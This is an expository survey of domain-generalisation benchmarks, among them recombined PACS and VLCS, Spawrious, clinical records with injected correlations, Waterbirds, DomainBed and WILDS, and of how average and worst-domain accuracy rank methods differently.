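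## Controlled experiments with recombined photographs

Colour is easier to notice than most shortcuts in photographs. Some researchers therefore build correlations of known direction into more realistic pictures by choosing which objects appear in which style or against which background. Readers can't make the exact predictions they could for coloured digits, but they can still calculate the score of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

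### PACS with style as the shortcut

Salaudeen and Koyejo left out the sketches in PACS and labelled the remaining pictures either "urban" (dogs, guitars, houses and people) or "non-urban" (elephants, giraffes and horses). They then sorted the pictures into three new domains. The numbers below are sums of the class sizes in PACS. The cartoons, for instance, include 389 dogs, 135 guitars, 288 houses and 405 people.

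| Domain | Urban pictures | Non-urban pictures | Share urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon–art | 1,217 cartoons | 741 paintings | 62.2% |
| Art–cartoon | 1,307 paintings | 1,127 cartoons | 53.7% |
| Photo | 1,087 photos | 583 photos | 65.1% |

When the researchers hold out the cartoon–art domain, the model trains on art–cartoon and photos. Every painting in this training data is urban and every cartoon is non-urban. A model that classifies pictures by this pattern will get every picture in the held-out domain wrong. Holding out art–cartoon instead reverses the pattern, and a model that relies on it will fail in the same way.

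Holding out the photos, unlike holding out either of the other two domains, does not test whether a model relies on style. Those two domains together contain all the cartoons and all the paintings in PACS, and 52% of the cartoons and 64% of the paintings are urban, so style only weakly predicts the label. The test is therefore close to ordinary PACS with fewer classes.

The labels contain no deliberate noise, so a perfect classifier could score close to 100% everywhere, compared with 75% on the coloured digits.

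### The ranking changes with the measure

Salaudeen and Koyejo compared seven methods on this dataset, choosing hyperparameters without data from the test domain. IB-ERM and IB-IRM in the table are ERM and IRM with an added penalty that limits how much information the features carry.

| Method | Average | Worst domain | Rank by average | Rank by worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCRI | 63.4 ± 0.2 | 62.3 ± 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
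| VREx | 58.8 ± 0.4 | 37.5 ± 1.1 | 2 | 3 |
| GroupDRO | 58.5 ± 0.4 | 37.7 ± 0.7 | 3 | 2 |
| ERM | 57.2 ± 0.7 | 31.2 ± 1.3 | 4 | 6 |
| IB-ERM | 56.3 ± 1.1 | 35.5 ± 0.4 | 5 | 4 |
| IB-IRM | 55.9 ± 1.2 | 33.8 ± 2.2 | 6 | 5 |
| IRM | 54.7 ± 0.8 | 30.3 ± 0.3 | 7 | 7 |

(The paper's text gives 33.8 as the worst-domain accuracy of VREx. The table has 37.5, as did the 2022 preprint, and 33.8 is the figure for IB-IRM.)

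ERM drops from fourth place to sixth when the ranking uses worst-domain accuracy instead of the average. Its average is about one point above those of IB-ERM and IB-IRM, but its worst-domain accuracy is 4.3 points below IB-ERM's and 2.6 points below IB-IRM's. VREx and GroupDRO also swap places, though the difference between them is within the error on both measures. TCRI leads both rankings, by 4.6 points on average accuracy and by 24.6 points on worst-domain accuracy.

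### What always answering "urban" would score

The per-domain scores in Salaudeen and Koyejo's preprint put that lead in a different light.

| Classifier | Cartoon–art | Art–cartoon | Photo | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "urban" | 62.2 | 53.7 | 65.1 | 60.3 | 53.7 |
| ERM | 31.2 | 42.8 | 97.6 | 57.2 | 31.2 |
| GroupDRO | 37.7 | 42.1 | 95.7 | 58.5 | 37.7 |
| TCRI | 62.8 | 62.3 | 65.0 | 63.4 | 62.3 |

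On photos, TCRI scores 32.6 points lower than ERM and almost exactly the same as a program that always answers "urban". It scores 0.6 points above that program on cartoon–art, and is clearly better than it only on art–cartoon, by 8.6 points.

Even the art–cartoon result may not come from recognising the objects. With oracle selection, IB-IRM scored 62.8 and 62.3 in the two mixed domains, the same as TCRI to a tenth of a point, and IRM also scored 62.8 on cartoon–art. Different algorithms seldom score this similarly unless their models make nearly the same predictions. The 62.3 is also very close to the share of urban pictures in the cartoon–art domain. The art–cartoon domain may not have had quite the composition that the paper describes.

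ERM scored well below the constant answer on the mixed domains, so it relied on style. TCRI avoided that mistake, but apparently by learning very little. A program that always answered "urban" would rank second in the table of seven methods on both the average and the minimum. On ColoredMNIST, a low average would have exposed such a program. Here it does not, because the other methods do so badly in two of the three domains that their averages fall below the constant answer's. The problem is visible in the photo column, but not in the average or the minimum.

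In the preprint, Salaudeen and Koyejo describe TCRI as very conservative and say that it sacrifices gains from information that is not domain-general. Its loss on photos is larger than this explains. ERM reached 97.6% on photos after training on pictures whose style was only weakly related to the label, so it must have recognised the objects, and TCRI lost this ability as well.

Their proof that TCRI finds the domain-general features assumes that both of its feature sets are correlated with the label. They note that one can verify this by testing whether the resulting predictors do better than chance. The final predictor did no better than chance on the photos, so this test could have caught the problem.

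According to the preprint, the scores above belong to the version of TCRI that penalises covariance, while the version that uses the HSIC statistic averaged 52.0% with a minimum of 35.1%, both lower than GroupDRO's. The 2024 paper, however, reports the average of 63.4% and minimum of 62.3% under the HSIC version's name.

With oracle selection, the HSIC version scored 64.0% on cartoon–art, 62.3% on art–cartoon and 82.4% on photos. It had learned something about photos in that case, though ERM scored 95.9% on them. No other method beat the HSIC version in either mixed domain, even with hyperparameters chosen on test data. None of the methods tested can therefore be said to have overcome the shortcut in this dataset.

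### The same design with VLCS

The preprint includes a second dataset of this kind, which the 2024 paper leaves out. This dataset groups the birds, dogs and people in VLCS as "animate" and the cars and chairs as "inanimate". One domain takes its animate pictures from SUN09 and its inanimate ones from LabelMe, another does the reverse, and VOC2007 stays as it was. The first row of the table again comes from the class sizes.

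| Classifier | SUN09–LabelMe | LabelMe–SUN09 | VOC2007 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "animate" | 50.3 | 40.8 | 66.6 | 52.6 | 40.8 |
| ERM | 37.9 | 47.1 | 82.7 | 55.9 | 37.9 |
| GroupDRO | 37.6 | 50.9 | 84.2 | 57.6 | 37.6 |
| IRM | 41.3 | 46.2 | 68.6 | 52.1 | 41.3 |
| TCRI with covariance | 49.6 | 50.4 | 55.7 | 51.9 | 49.6 |
| TCRI with HSIC | 49.5 | 43.9 | 60.6 | 51.3 | 43.9 |

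Among the eight methods in the preprint, the two versions of TCRI have the highest minima and the lowest averages. Choosing by minimum would favour the covariance version, while choosing by average would favour GroupDRO. All eight minima are below the 50% expected from a coin toss, and on VOC2007 both versions of TCRI score lower than always giving the same answer would.

ERM scored 82.7% on VOC2007 but only 37.9% in the first mixed domain, a weakness that is not apparent from its 55.9% average. But the minimum does not identify a good replacement for ERM. Under oracle selection, the case for TCRI is stronger here than on PACS. The HSIC version scored 54.5%, 52.9% and 79.0%, for an average of 62.1% and a minimum of 52.9%, compared with 58.3% and 41.1% for ERM. Training had produced models better than ERM by both measures, but TCRI's usual selection rule did not select them.

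### Dogs on the wrong background

More classes make it harder to score well by chance. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses equal numbers of bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis, so a model that always gives the same answer scores only 25%. The researchers used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program, to generate pictures of the dogs on a beach, in a desert, on dirt, in a jungle, in mountains and in snow. A second program captioned each picture, and the researchers discarded those whose captions lacked important keywords such as "dog". The collection has 152,064 images in six datasets.

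Three of the datasets contain one-to-one correlations, in which each breed has its own background. In the easiest, 97% of the bulldogs in one training domain and 87% in the other are in a desert, and the rest are on a beach. The same percentages apply to the other breeds, with labradors mostly on dirt, dachshunds in the jungle and corgis in snow, and the rest on a beach. In the test domain, bulldogs swap backgrounds with labradors, and dachshunds with corgis. A model that relied only on the background would get every test picture wrong.

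The other three contain many-to-many correlations, which link a pair of breeds to a pair of backgrounds. In the easiest of these, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on dirt and in the jungle, while labradors and corgis appear in snow and on the beach. Across all the training data, one can tell from the background which pair a dog belongs to, but not which breed it is. The pairs swap backgrounds in the test domain.

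Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, with six methods. The table shows four of them. CORAL penalises differences between training domains in the mean and covariance of the network's features.

| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 77.5 | 80.6 | 75.5 | 89.7 |
| One-to-one, medium | 76.6 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 81.1 |
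| One-to-one, hard | 71.3 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 79.7 |
| Many-to-many, easy | 83.8 | 80.0 | 76.2 | 81.3 |
| Many-to-many, medium | 53.1 | 61.0 | 67.8 | 65.2 |
| Many-to-many, hard | 58.7 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 68.0 |
| Average | 70.2 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 77.5 |

ERM had the lowest average of the six methods, 7.3 points behind CORAL, a much larger gap than on most benchmarks. CORAL achieved this lead with hyperparameters chosen on training-domain data. Every method scored 98% to 99% on new images from the training domains, so in-distribution accuracy did not reveal the difference. ERM's mistakes also fit the explanation. In the hard one-to-one dataset, for example, it mistook bulldogs in the mountains for dachshunds, which had mostly appeared in the mountains during training.

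Two features of the design may exaggerate the gap. The researchers used ERM's own performance to sort combinations of breeds and backgrounds into easy, medium and hard, so a combination could enter the hard group partly because ERM happened to do badly on it. The other methods also got an additional search over their own hyperparameters. The order of methods depends on the network. With the smaller ResNet-18, IRM came last at 60.6%, ERM reached 63.1%, and MMD-AAE, which also matches features between domains, was best at 71.9%. MMD-AAE scored lower with the large network, at 70.2%.

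Each Spawrious dataset has a single test domain, so its average and worst-domain accuracy are the same. The designers deliberately reversed the correlation in that domain. The last row averages over datasets, so it does not show that ERM was better than CORAL on one of them and 12 points worse on two others.

### Correlations injected into hospital records

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, added correlations to medical data. Their main task was to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours of the hospital stay. They used the records of 30,680 patients from across the United States, training on hospitals in the Midwest, West and Northeast and testing on hospitals in the South. They measured performance by AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

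On the unmodified records, ERM had an AUC of 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.852 for a model trained on southern patients. ERM therefore did no worse for having had no southern training data. Testing on an unseen domain like this cannot show whether an algorithm performs well under a shift.

The researchers then gave the model an extra input, a copy of the correct answer with some of its values flipped. They flipped 0%, 10% and 20% of the values in the three training regions and 90% in the South. ERM's AUC fell to 0.305. Like the 10% accuracy on the coloured digits, this is so far below guessing that it points to a reversed correlation. The best of the seven other algorithms reached 0.400, far below the 0.879 that a model could reach by ignoring the extra input.

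The algorithms helped noticeably only where ERM had failed completely, and they improved on it less when the correlation was weaker. With an average of 30% of the values flipped in training, ERM scored 0.694 and the best algorithm 0.726. At 50%, they scored 0.865 and 0.872.

The choice of validation data made a larger difference than the choice of algorithm. The researchers set aside patients from hospitals with no recorded region and flipped half of their values for the extra input, which made that input useless. When they used these patients to select hyperparameters, ERM's score under the strongest correlation rose from 0.305 to 0.678, and IRM scored highest at 0.733. A validation domain that only weakens the shortcut was enough to select much better models, without any data from the South.

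They also shifted patients' measured weight on admission by an amount that depended on the outcome. When they made the size of this shift vary more between training regions, ERM's AUC rose from 0.388 to 0.556. This agrees with the theoretical result that differences between training domains help a learner recognise an unstable feature.

For chest X-rays they used a subtler correlation, removing images so that pneumonia was more common among men than among women in the training hospitals (20% and 2% in one of them) but equally common in the test hospital. ERM had an AUC of 0.640 and CORAL, the best algorithm, 0.653, a difference well within the error. Without the manipulation, ERM had 0.718, and a model trained at the test hospital had 0.841. No algorithm was consistently both more accurate than ERM and more even in its treatment of men and women.

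Zhang and colleagues define the goal of domain generalisation as minimising risk in the worst of all environments. They then test models in a single environment and set its difficulty themselves, as was done for Spawrious.

### The minimum depends on how hard the designers made the worst domain

Researchers who add a shift to a dataset also choose its strength. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) examines the effect of that choice, using handwritten digits with ten increasing levels of random noise. It covers ERM and more than 20 domain-generalisation algorithms, trained on data with the lower noise levels.

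The models that did best at one level of noise lost more than 10% of their accuracy, on average, at a slightly stronger level. For some algorithms, the relative loss between a milder and a stronger level reached 73.1%. The ranking of the algorithms also changed, because several, including ERM, were very accurate under light noise but poor under heavy noise. Others did much better than ERM under heavy noise and much worse elsewhere. Larger networks narrowed these differences but did not remove them.

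If each noise level is a domain, the lowest score will usually come from the noisiest one. A ranking by worst-domain accuracy then depends on the highest noise level the designers chose, and adding a noisier level could change the order. An average over the levels has a similar weakness, because it depends on how many mild and how many severe levels they included.

Robustness to the strongest shift doesn't always carry over to weaker ones. Models trained on clean and very noisy digits also coped with the noise levels in between, but training on upright and strongly rotated digits did not give the same robustness to smaller rotations, and could even lower accuracy on slightly rotated digits. A benchmark therefore has to include the milder domains that a user is more likely to meet, because a good score in the most extreme domain doesn't guarantee a good score in those.

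The study points out that Spawrious has three levels of difficulty but that its designers did not examine how performance at one level relates to performance at another. The three one-to-one datasets also use the same percentages and differ only in how breeds are paired with backgrounds, so the levels do not form a scale of severity.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and the worst group

Research on spurious correlations most often uses two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, that contain no unseen domain. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are over water and 95% of the landbirds are over land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. They also used CelebA, a collection of portraits, to test GroupDRO. In that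 task, the label is blond hair and the correlated attribute is the person's sex.

Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and attribute, and researchers report the worst-group accuracy. Overall accuracy would be of little use, because a model that judged birds by the background could still be right about 95% of the time on images distributed like the training data.

Worst-group accuracy is in one respect easier to interpret than worst-domain accuracy, because the groups differ only in background and label. A low score for waterbirds on land is therefore direct evidence that the model uses the background as a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy is also an easier test, because all four groups occur in training and a method can give the rare ones more weight. With such an adjustment, GroupDRO reaches a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% on Waterbirds. Lynch and colleagues cite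 this result as a reason for wanting harder benchmarks.

High worst-group accuracy may not last when the makeup of the group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes versions of three datasets in which the minority group differs between the training and test data. In Waterbirds, for example, the mix of species in that group changes. Most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy on these versions. PDE, which did slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data, lost about 34.7%. Methods that improve accuracy on a known group can therefore still fail on new members of it, and this failure is closer to the problem of an unseen domain.

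### Benchmarks that disagree about the best method

If these datasets all measured the same ability, they should favour the same methods. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, checked this with published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. The best method on Waterbirds was DFR, which retrains just the last layer of a network on data balanced between groups. On NICO++ it was second-worst. (In their own runs, a different method, LISA, came first on Waterbirds.)

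Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark of spurious correlations:

- ERM failure: a model trained with ERM must be much less accurate on some groups than on others.
- Discriminative power: different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

The third criterion needs a measure of similarity. They train one model with ERM and another with weights that make each group count equally, so that the shortcut no longer pays. They then compare how probable each model considers the correct labels in the worst group:

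$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels}\mid\text{ERM model})}.$$

A large *K* means that the spurious correlation accounts for much of the difficulty. Strengthening the correlation in Waterbirds raised *K*, and blurring the backgrounds with noise lowered it. A copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds had the same *K* as the original.

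| Benchmark | *K* | Spread of ERM's accuracy across groups (standard deviation) | Best worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 87.8 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 87.0 |
| ColoredMNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 71.1 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 78.2 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | 37.8 |

ImageNetBG, a set of photographs for studying the influence of backgrounds, fails all three criteria. ERM is about equally accurate on all its groups, so the dataset has no real worst group, and a ranking by worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect noise. MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, meets the first two criteria but not the third.

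NICO++ has a clear worst group, but its *K* is negative, so the reweighted model was worse there than ERM. Something other than a spurious correlation makes that group difficult, which leaves little for a method that removes shortcuts to correct. The method's low rank on NICO++ does not contradict its high rank on Waterbirds, because worst-group accuracy measures general difficulty in NICO++ and reliance on a shortcut in Waterbirds.

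Chance may add to the disagreement. In Bell and colleagues' own runs on NICO++, three methods had worst-group accuracies of 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, or 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45. These even steps suggest that the worst group contains at most a few dozen test images. If so, the best method beat GroupDRO, the lowest of the three, by one or two images.

*K* has its own weakness, because it measures how much reweighting helps, and reweighting is one of the methods being compared. Replacing reweighting with GroupDRO gave almost identical results, but GroupDRO also weights groups, giving more weight to those with high losses. Both methods need group labels, which the makers of a new dataset may not have.

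Bell and colleagues suggest that a developer compute *K* for the new problem, find the benchmark with the closest value and use the method that did best on it. On five of the eight datasets they tested, this rule did at least as well as choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks or over the valid ones. The gains were small, such as 59.3% instead of 58.7% on photographs of household objects from around the world. On MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, the rule chose a method that scored 72.3%, while the method with the best average over valid benchmarks scored 80.0%.

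## Comparisons of many algorithms under one protocol

Published scores for domain-generalisation methods are hard to compare, because researchers have used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to remove these differences. They ran 14 algorithms on the seven datasets under leave-one-domain-out, with 20 combinations of hyperparameters and three repetitions. By their count this took 58,000 trained models. (Their first preprint had nine algorithms and 45,900 models.)

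With training-domain validation, ERM averaged 66.6% over the seven datasets. Only four algorithms scored higher, and none of the improvements was statistically significant:

- CORAL (67.5%) aligns the features of the training domains.
- SagNet (67.2%) randomises the style of images and keeps their content.
- Mixup (66.7%) trains on blends of images from different domains.
- MLDG (66.7%) simulates a test on an unseen domain during training.

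The differences are small partly because most of these algorithms contain ERM as a special case. For example, IRM with a penalty weight close to zero is nearly the same as ERM.

Network size mattered more than the algorithm. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's overall average from 62.8% to 66.6%, even though that average includes two digit datasets that use neither network. Some of the older methods that ERM outperformed had used ResNet-18.

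The preprint claimed that ERM matched or beat the best published results on every dataset. The published version claims this only for the average, because a newer method, RSC, had a reported accuracy of 87.8% on PACS, against ERM's 85.5%. RSC scored 85.2% in DomainBed's own runs. Over the four datasets in this comparison, ERM averaged 81.9% and the best published competitors 81.6%. If we instead average the lowest domain accuracy from each dataset, the competitors lead, with about 74% against ERM's 73.0%. Neither comparison is a fair test of the algorithms, because the competitors' figures come from other implementations.

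### Choosing hyperparameters without the test domain

DomainBed reports every result under training-domain validation, oracle selection and a third rule, leave-one-domain-out validation, which repeats the benchmark's procedure inside the training data. If sketches are the held-out domain in PACS, the researcher trains three models for each combination of hyperparameters, one without paintings, one without cartoons and one without photos, and tests each on the domain left out of its training. The researcher then picks the combination with the highest average accuracy, uses it to train a model on all three domains, and tests that model on sketches.

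Training-domain validation assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that all domains are drawn from one population and aims for the best average, so it favours typical domains over the worst one. Oracle selection needs neither assumption, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They let it evaluate each hyperparameter combination on the test domain only once, after training has finished.

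| Selection rule | ERM, all datasets | CORAL, all datasets | ERM on ColoredMNIST | ERM on PACS | ERM on Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 85.5 | 46.1 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.2 | 65.0 | 36.7 | 83.0 | 41.4 |
| Oracle selection | 68.7 | 69.2 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 53.0 |

ERM's overall score varies by 5.5 points depending on the model-selection rule, which is far more than the gap between ERM and CORAL under any single rule. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's table, CORAL beats ERM by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation, although they write that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any rule.

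That rule does badly on ColoredMNIST because only two domains remain for training. If these are +80% and −90%, each validation model trains on one and learns to predict from colour, so it gets most of the other wrong. A model that has learned nothing scores higher, at 50%. Under this rule, ERM's accuracy on the +90% and +80% domains was 50.0% and 50.1%, compared with about 72% under training-domain validation.

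Accuracy on a separate validation domain may not predict accuracy on the test domain. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, tested this on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from five hospitals. They trained models on slides from three hospitals and measured accuracy on slides from the other two during training. Accuracy at one unseen hospital had practically no correlation with accuracy at the other.

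The choice of selection rule also changes which algorithm ranks first. On PACS, with training-domain validation, SagNet has both the highest average and the highest minimum accuracy. With leave-one-domain-out validation, MTL has the highest average and MLDG has the highest minimum. (MTL developed from the 2011 blood-cell method that gives the classifier a summary of each domain.) With oracle selection, MMD and VREx tie for the highest average, and CORAL and VREx tie for the highest minimum.

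### From 31 domains to one number

DomainBed's overall score is an average of dataset averages, so each of the three ColoredMNIST domains counts for 1/21 of the total and each of the six DomainNet domains for 1/42, even though DomainNet has eight times as many images as ColoredMNIST.

An algorithm's result on a single dataset or domain can shift its overall average by more than the usual difference between algorithms. ARM's unusually high score on one ColoredMNIST domain adds about half a point to its overall average. MMD, which matches feature distributions between domains, comes last with 63.3%. It trails ERM by 3.3 points, 2.5 of which come from DomainNet. Its average on DomainNet is 23.4% with a standard error of 9.5, which suggests that some of its training runs failed.

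The lowest score over all 31 domains would be useless as a replacement. It lies between 8.7% and 10.5% for every algorithm, and it comes from quick drawings with 345 classes for some algorithms and from coloured digits with two classes for others.

A more sensible alternative is to take the minimum on each dataset and average the seven minima. Using DomainBed's tables, the result is 50.0% for ERM and 51.2% for both SagNet and CORAL, the two best algorithms. ERM ranks sixth instead of fifth, and no algorithm beats it by more than 1.3 points. ERM is therefore hard to beat even when average accuracy is not the measure.

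### Rankings on PACS and VLCS

The order of the other algorithms depends on the measure. The table gives scores under training-domain validation, with ranks in brackets. The minimum is the lowest of the four domain scores, each averaged over the three repetitions. DANN trains the network to produce features from which a second network cannot predict the domain, and CDANN does the same within each class. RSC switches off the most active features during training.

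| Algorithm | PACS average | PACS minimum | VLCS average | VLCS minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SagNet | 86.3 (1) | 80.0 (1) | 77.8 (5) | 64.5 (7) |
| CORAL | 86.2 (2) | 78.8 (3) | 78.8 (1) | 66.1 (1) |
| ERM | 85.5 (3) | 79.3 (2) | 77.5 (7) | 64.3 (9) |
| RSC | 85.2 (4) | 78.2 (5) | 77.1 (13) | 62.5 (14) |
| ARM | 85.1 (5) | 76.8 (8) | 77.6 (6) | 63.6 (12) |
| MLDG | 84.9 (6) | 76.6 (9) | 77.2 (11) | 65.2 (2) |
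| VREx | 84.9 (6) | 77.7 (6) | 78.3 (4) | 64.4 (8) |
| Mixup | 84.6 (8) | 75.8 (12) | 77.4 (10) | 64.8 (6) |
| MMD | 84.6 (8) | 76.5 (10) | 77.5 (7) | 64.0 (11) |
| MTL | 84.6 (8) | 77.1 (7) | 77.2 (11) | 64.3 (9) |
| GroupDRO | 84.4 (11) | 78.3 (4) | 76.7 (14) | 63.4 (13) |
| DANN | 83.6 (12) | 73.5 (13) | 78.6 (2) | 65.1 (3) |
| IRM | 83.5 (13) | 76.1 (11) | 78.5 (3) | 64.9 (5) |
| CDANN | 82.6 (14) | 73.5 (13) | 77.5 (7) | 65.1 (3) |

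The winner on each dataset is the same by average and minimum accuracy, but the order below it changes. On PACS, GroupDRO rises from 11th by average to fourth by minimum, as one would hope from a method that minimises the highest training loss, but on VLCS it is near the bottom by both measures. MLDG rises from 11th to second on VLCS but falls from sixth to ninth on PACS.

The rank correlation between methods' average accuracy and their worst-domain accuracy is 0.81 on PACS and 0.54 on VLCS, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation between the two datasets' rankings by average accuracy is only 0.09, so a method's rank on one dataset barely predicts its rank on the other. Changing the dataset therefore alters the order much more than changing the measure does.

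Many of the differences between algorithms are too small to interpret. When the algorithms are ranked by worst-domain accuracy on PACS, only 1.8 points separate fourth place from tenth, and GroupDRO's accuracy on sketches has a standard error of 2.0 points.

### Difficult domains and spurious correlations

Within each of these datasets, the algorithms nearly always score lowest on the same domain. All 14 do worst on LabelMe in VLCS, on clip art in Office-Home and on quick drawings in DomainNet. In PACS, 12 do worst on sketches and two on cartoons. Ranking algorithms by their worst-domain accuracy on VLCS is therefore the same as ranking them by their accuracy on LabelMe.

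The LabelMe scores are consistent with a domain that is difficult for every method. If a shortcut caused the difficulty, methods designed to remove shortcuts would probably do clearly better, at least under oracle selection, where the researcher can choose hyperparameters on the test domain. Under oracle selection, scores range only from 65.9% to 68.8% on LabelMe, compared with 24.9% to 58.5% on the reversed domain of ColoredMNIST.

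A held-out domain can be difficult even when the classifier does not rely on a shortcut. For instance, if many LabelMe photographs showed a street with both a person and a car, a classifier could not reliably predict which one the annotator had chosen as the label. In PACS, holding out the sketches also leaves less training data than holding out any other domain.

The pattern does not rule out shortcuts, because all 14 algorithms might rely on the same one. All six existing methods that Salaudeen and Koyejo tested on their rearranged version of PACS relied on the same shortcut and scored below 40% in their worst domain. DomainBed has no reference model trained on LabelMe itself that would show whether the domain is simply hard. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether accuracy within the domain is the upper limit, and they doubt that generalisation is possible on some of the datasets.

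### Seven methods on camera-trap photographs

On Terra Incognita, Salaudeen and Koyejo found the same order by both measures.

| Method | Average | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| TCRI | 49.2 ± 0.3 | 40.4 ± 1.6 |
| GroupDRO | 47.8 ± 0.9 | 39.9 ± 0.7 |
| IB-ERM | 46.0 ± 1.4 | 39.3 ± 1.1 |
| VREx | 45.1 ± 0.4 | 38.1 ± 1.3 |
| ERM | 44.2 ± 1.8 | 35.1 ± 2.8 |
| IRM | 38.9 ± 3.7 | 32.6 ± 4.7 |
| IB-IRM | 37.0 ± 2.8 | 29.6 ± 4.1 |

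The averages here differ by up to 12 points, compared with two points on VLCS. When some methods are much worse than others on every domain, the average and the minimum tend to rank the methods similarly. Chance may also have contributed to the agreement, since the worst-domain scores of the top three methods are within 1.1 points of each other.

DomainBed's results on the same four cameras show that average and worst-domain accuracy can rank an algorithm very differently. SagNet is first by both measures, with an average of 48.6% and a minimum of 40.4%, almost exactly TCRI's scores. But Mixup has the second-highest average (47.9%) and the lowest minimum of all 14 algorithms (33.9%). It beat ERM by ten points at one camera, where it scored 59.6%, but was slightly worse than ERM at the most difficult one.

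The two studies also rank individual methods differently. IRM averaged 47.6% and GroupDRO 43.2% in DomainBed, but 38.9% and 47.8% respectively in Salaudeen and Koyejo's runs. Both studies chose hyperparameters by training-domain validation, so the order of these methods depends on experimental details that neither measure captures.

Salaudeen and Koyejo assign Terra Incognita to the causal graph in which the spurious feature adds nothing to the domain-general one, so they expect ERM to be sufficient. A low score at one camera would then reflect how hard that location is, and TCRI's five-point lead over ERM would have to come from something other than removing a spurious correlation. With oracle selection, TCRI loses its lead in the average to ERM, which has the highest at 52.9% against TCRI's 51.2%, although Salaudeen and Koyejo write that TCRI is best on both measures. TCRI still has the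 highest minimum, but by only one point over ERM (43.0% against 42.0%).

Galstyan and colleagues consider Terra Incognita the only realistic dataset in DomainBed, but note that class frequencies differ substantially between its cameras, which can lower the score at one camera even if the background has no influence.

### How WILDS chose its metrics

In WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose an official metric for each dataset with experts from its field. For four of the ten datasets, the metric measures the lower end of performance.

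| Dataset | New at test time | Official metric | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years | Accuracy in the worst of five world regions | Some regions have far less data, and the model should work equally well in all |
| PovertyMap (satellite images) | Other countries | The lower of the urban and rural correlations between predicted and surveyed wealth | Predicting wealth within either kind of area is especially hard |
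| CivilComments (online comments) | Comments on other articles | Lowest accuracy on toxic or non-toxic comments that mention one of eight identities | Classifiers learn to associate mentions of some identities with toxicity |
| Amazon (product reviews) | Other reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | A model can do well on average and poorly for some users |

These choices offer only limited support for reporting worst-domain accuracy. The world regions, the two kinds of area and the eight identities all occur in the training data, so the first three metrics are worst-group scores. PovertyMap tests on unseen countries but does not report the worst country. Only the Amazon metric ranks unseen domains, and it uses a percentile rather than the minimum. With so many reviewers, the lowest accuracy would probably belong to someone with a few unusual reviews.

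The official WILDS metrics for unseen hospitals, cameras and laboratory batches are different kinds of averages. Koh and colleagues evaluate models on the camera-trap data with a score that weights every species equally, because rare and endangered species are the most important to monitor. This also protects against a misleading average, but across classes rather than domains. According to the WILDS website, the metrics have stayed the same since the first release, although version 2.0 added unlabelled data.

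WILDS also includes the reference models that DomainBed lacks. On FMoW, Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training data with images from the later test period. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6% on roughly the same test images, so the change over time accounts for much of the low score. The remaining errors have other causes, such as the small amount of data from some regions.

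Training for the worst group helped when the test groups also appeared in the training data. GroupDRO raised the official score on CivilComments from 56.0% to 70.0%, although balancing the classes did about as well. GroupDRO scored lower than ERM on the other three datasets in the table. ERM had the best score on eight of the ten datasets, in line with DomainBed's results.

### Splitting the error into four parts

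A low accuracy does not show which part of a network failed. Galstyan and colleagues divide a network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier that assigns a label to the list. They then measure four error rates:

- $E_{\text{train}}$ is the network's error on the training domains.
- $E_{\text{sep}}$ is the lowest error on the test domains that any final classifier could achieve with the network's features.
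- $E_{\text{joint}}$ is the error on the test domains of the classifier that works best on the training and test domains together.
- $E_{\text{test}}$ is the actual error on the test domains.

The test error is then the sum of four parts:

$$E_{\text{test}}=E_{\text{train}}+(E_{\text{sep}}-E_{\text{train}})+(E_{\text{joint}}-E_{\text{sep}})+(E_{\text{test}}-E_{\text{joint}}).$$

Suppose the four error rates are 2%, 10%, 14% and 30%. The network fails to fit 2% of the training data. Another 8 points come from features that do not separate the classes in the test domain, and 4 from the lack of a single classifier that suits all the domains. The last 16 points come from training, which did not find a better final classifier that exists for the same features.

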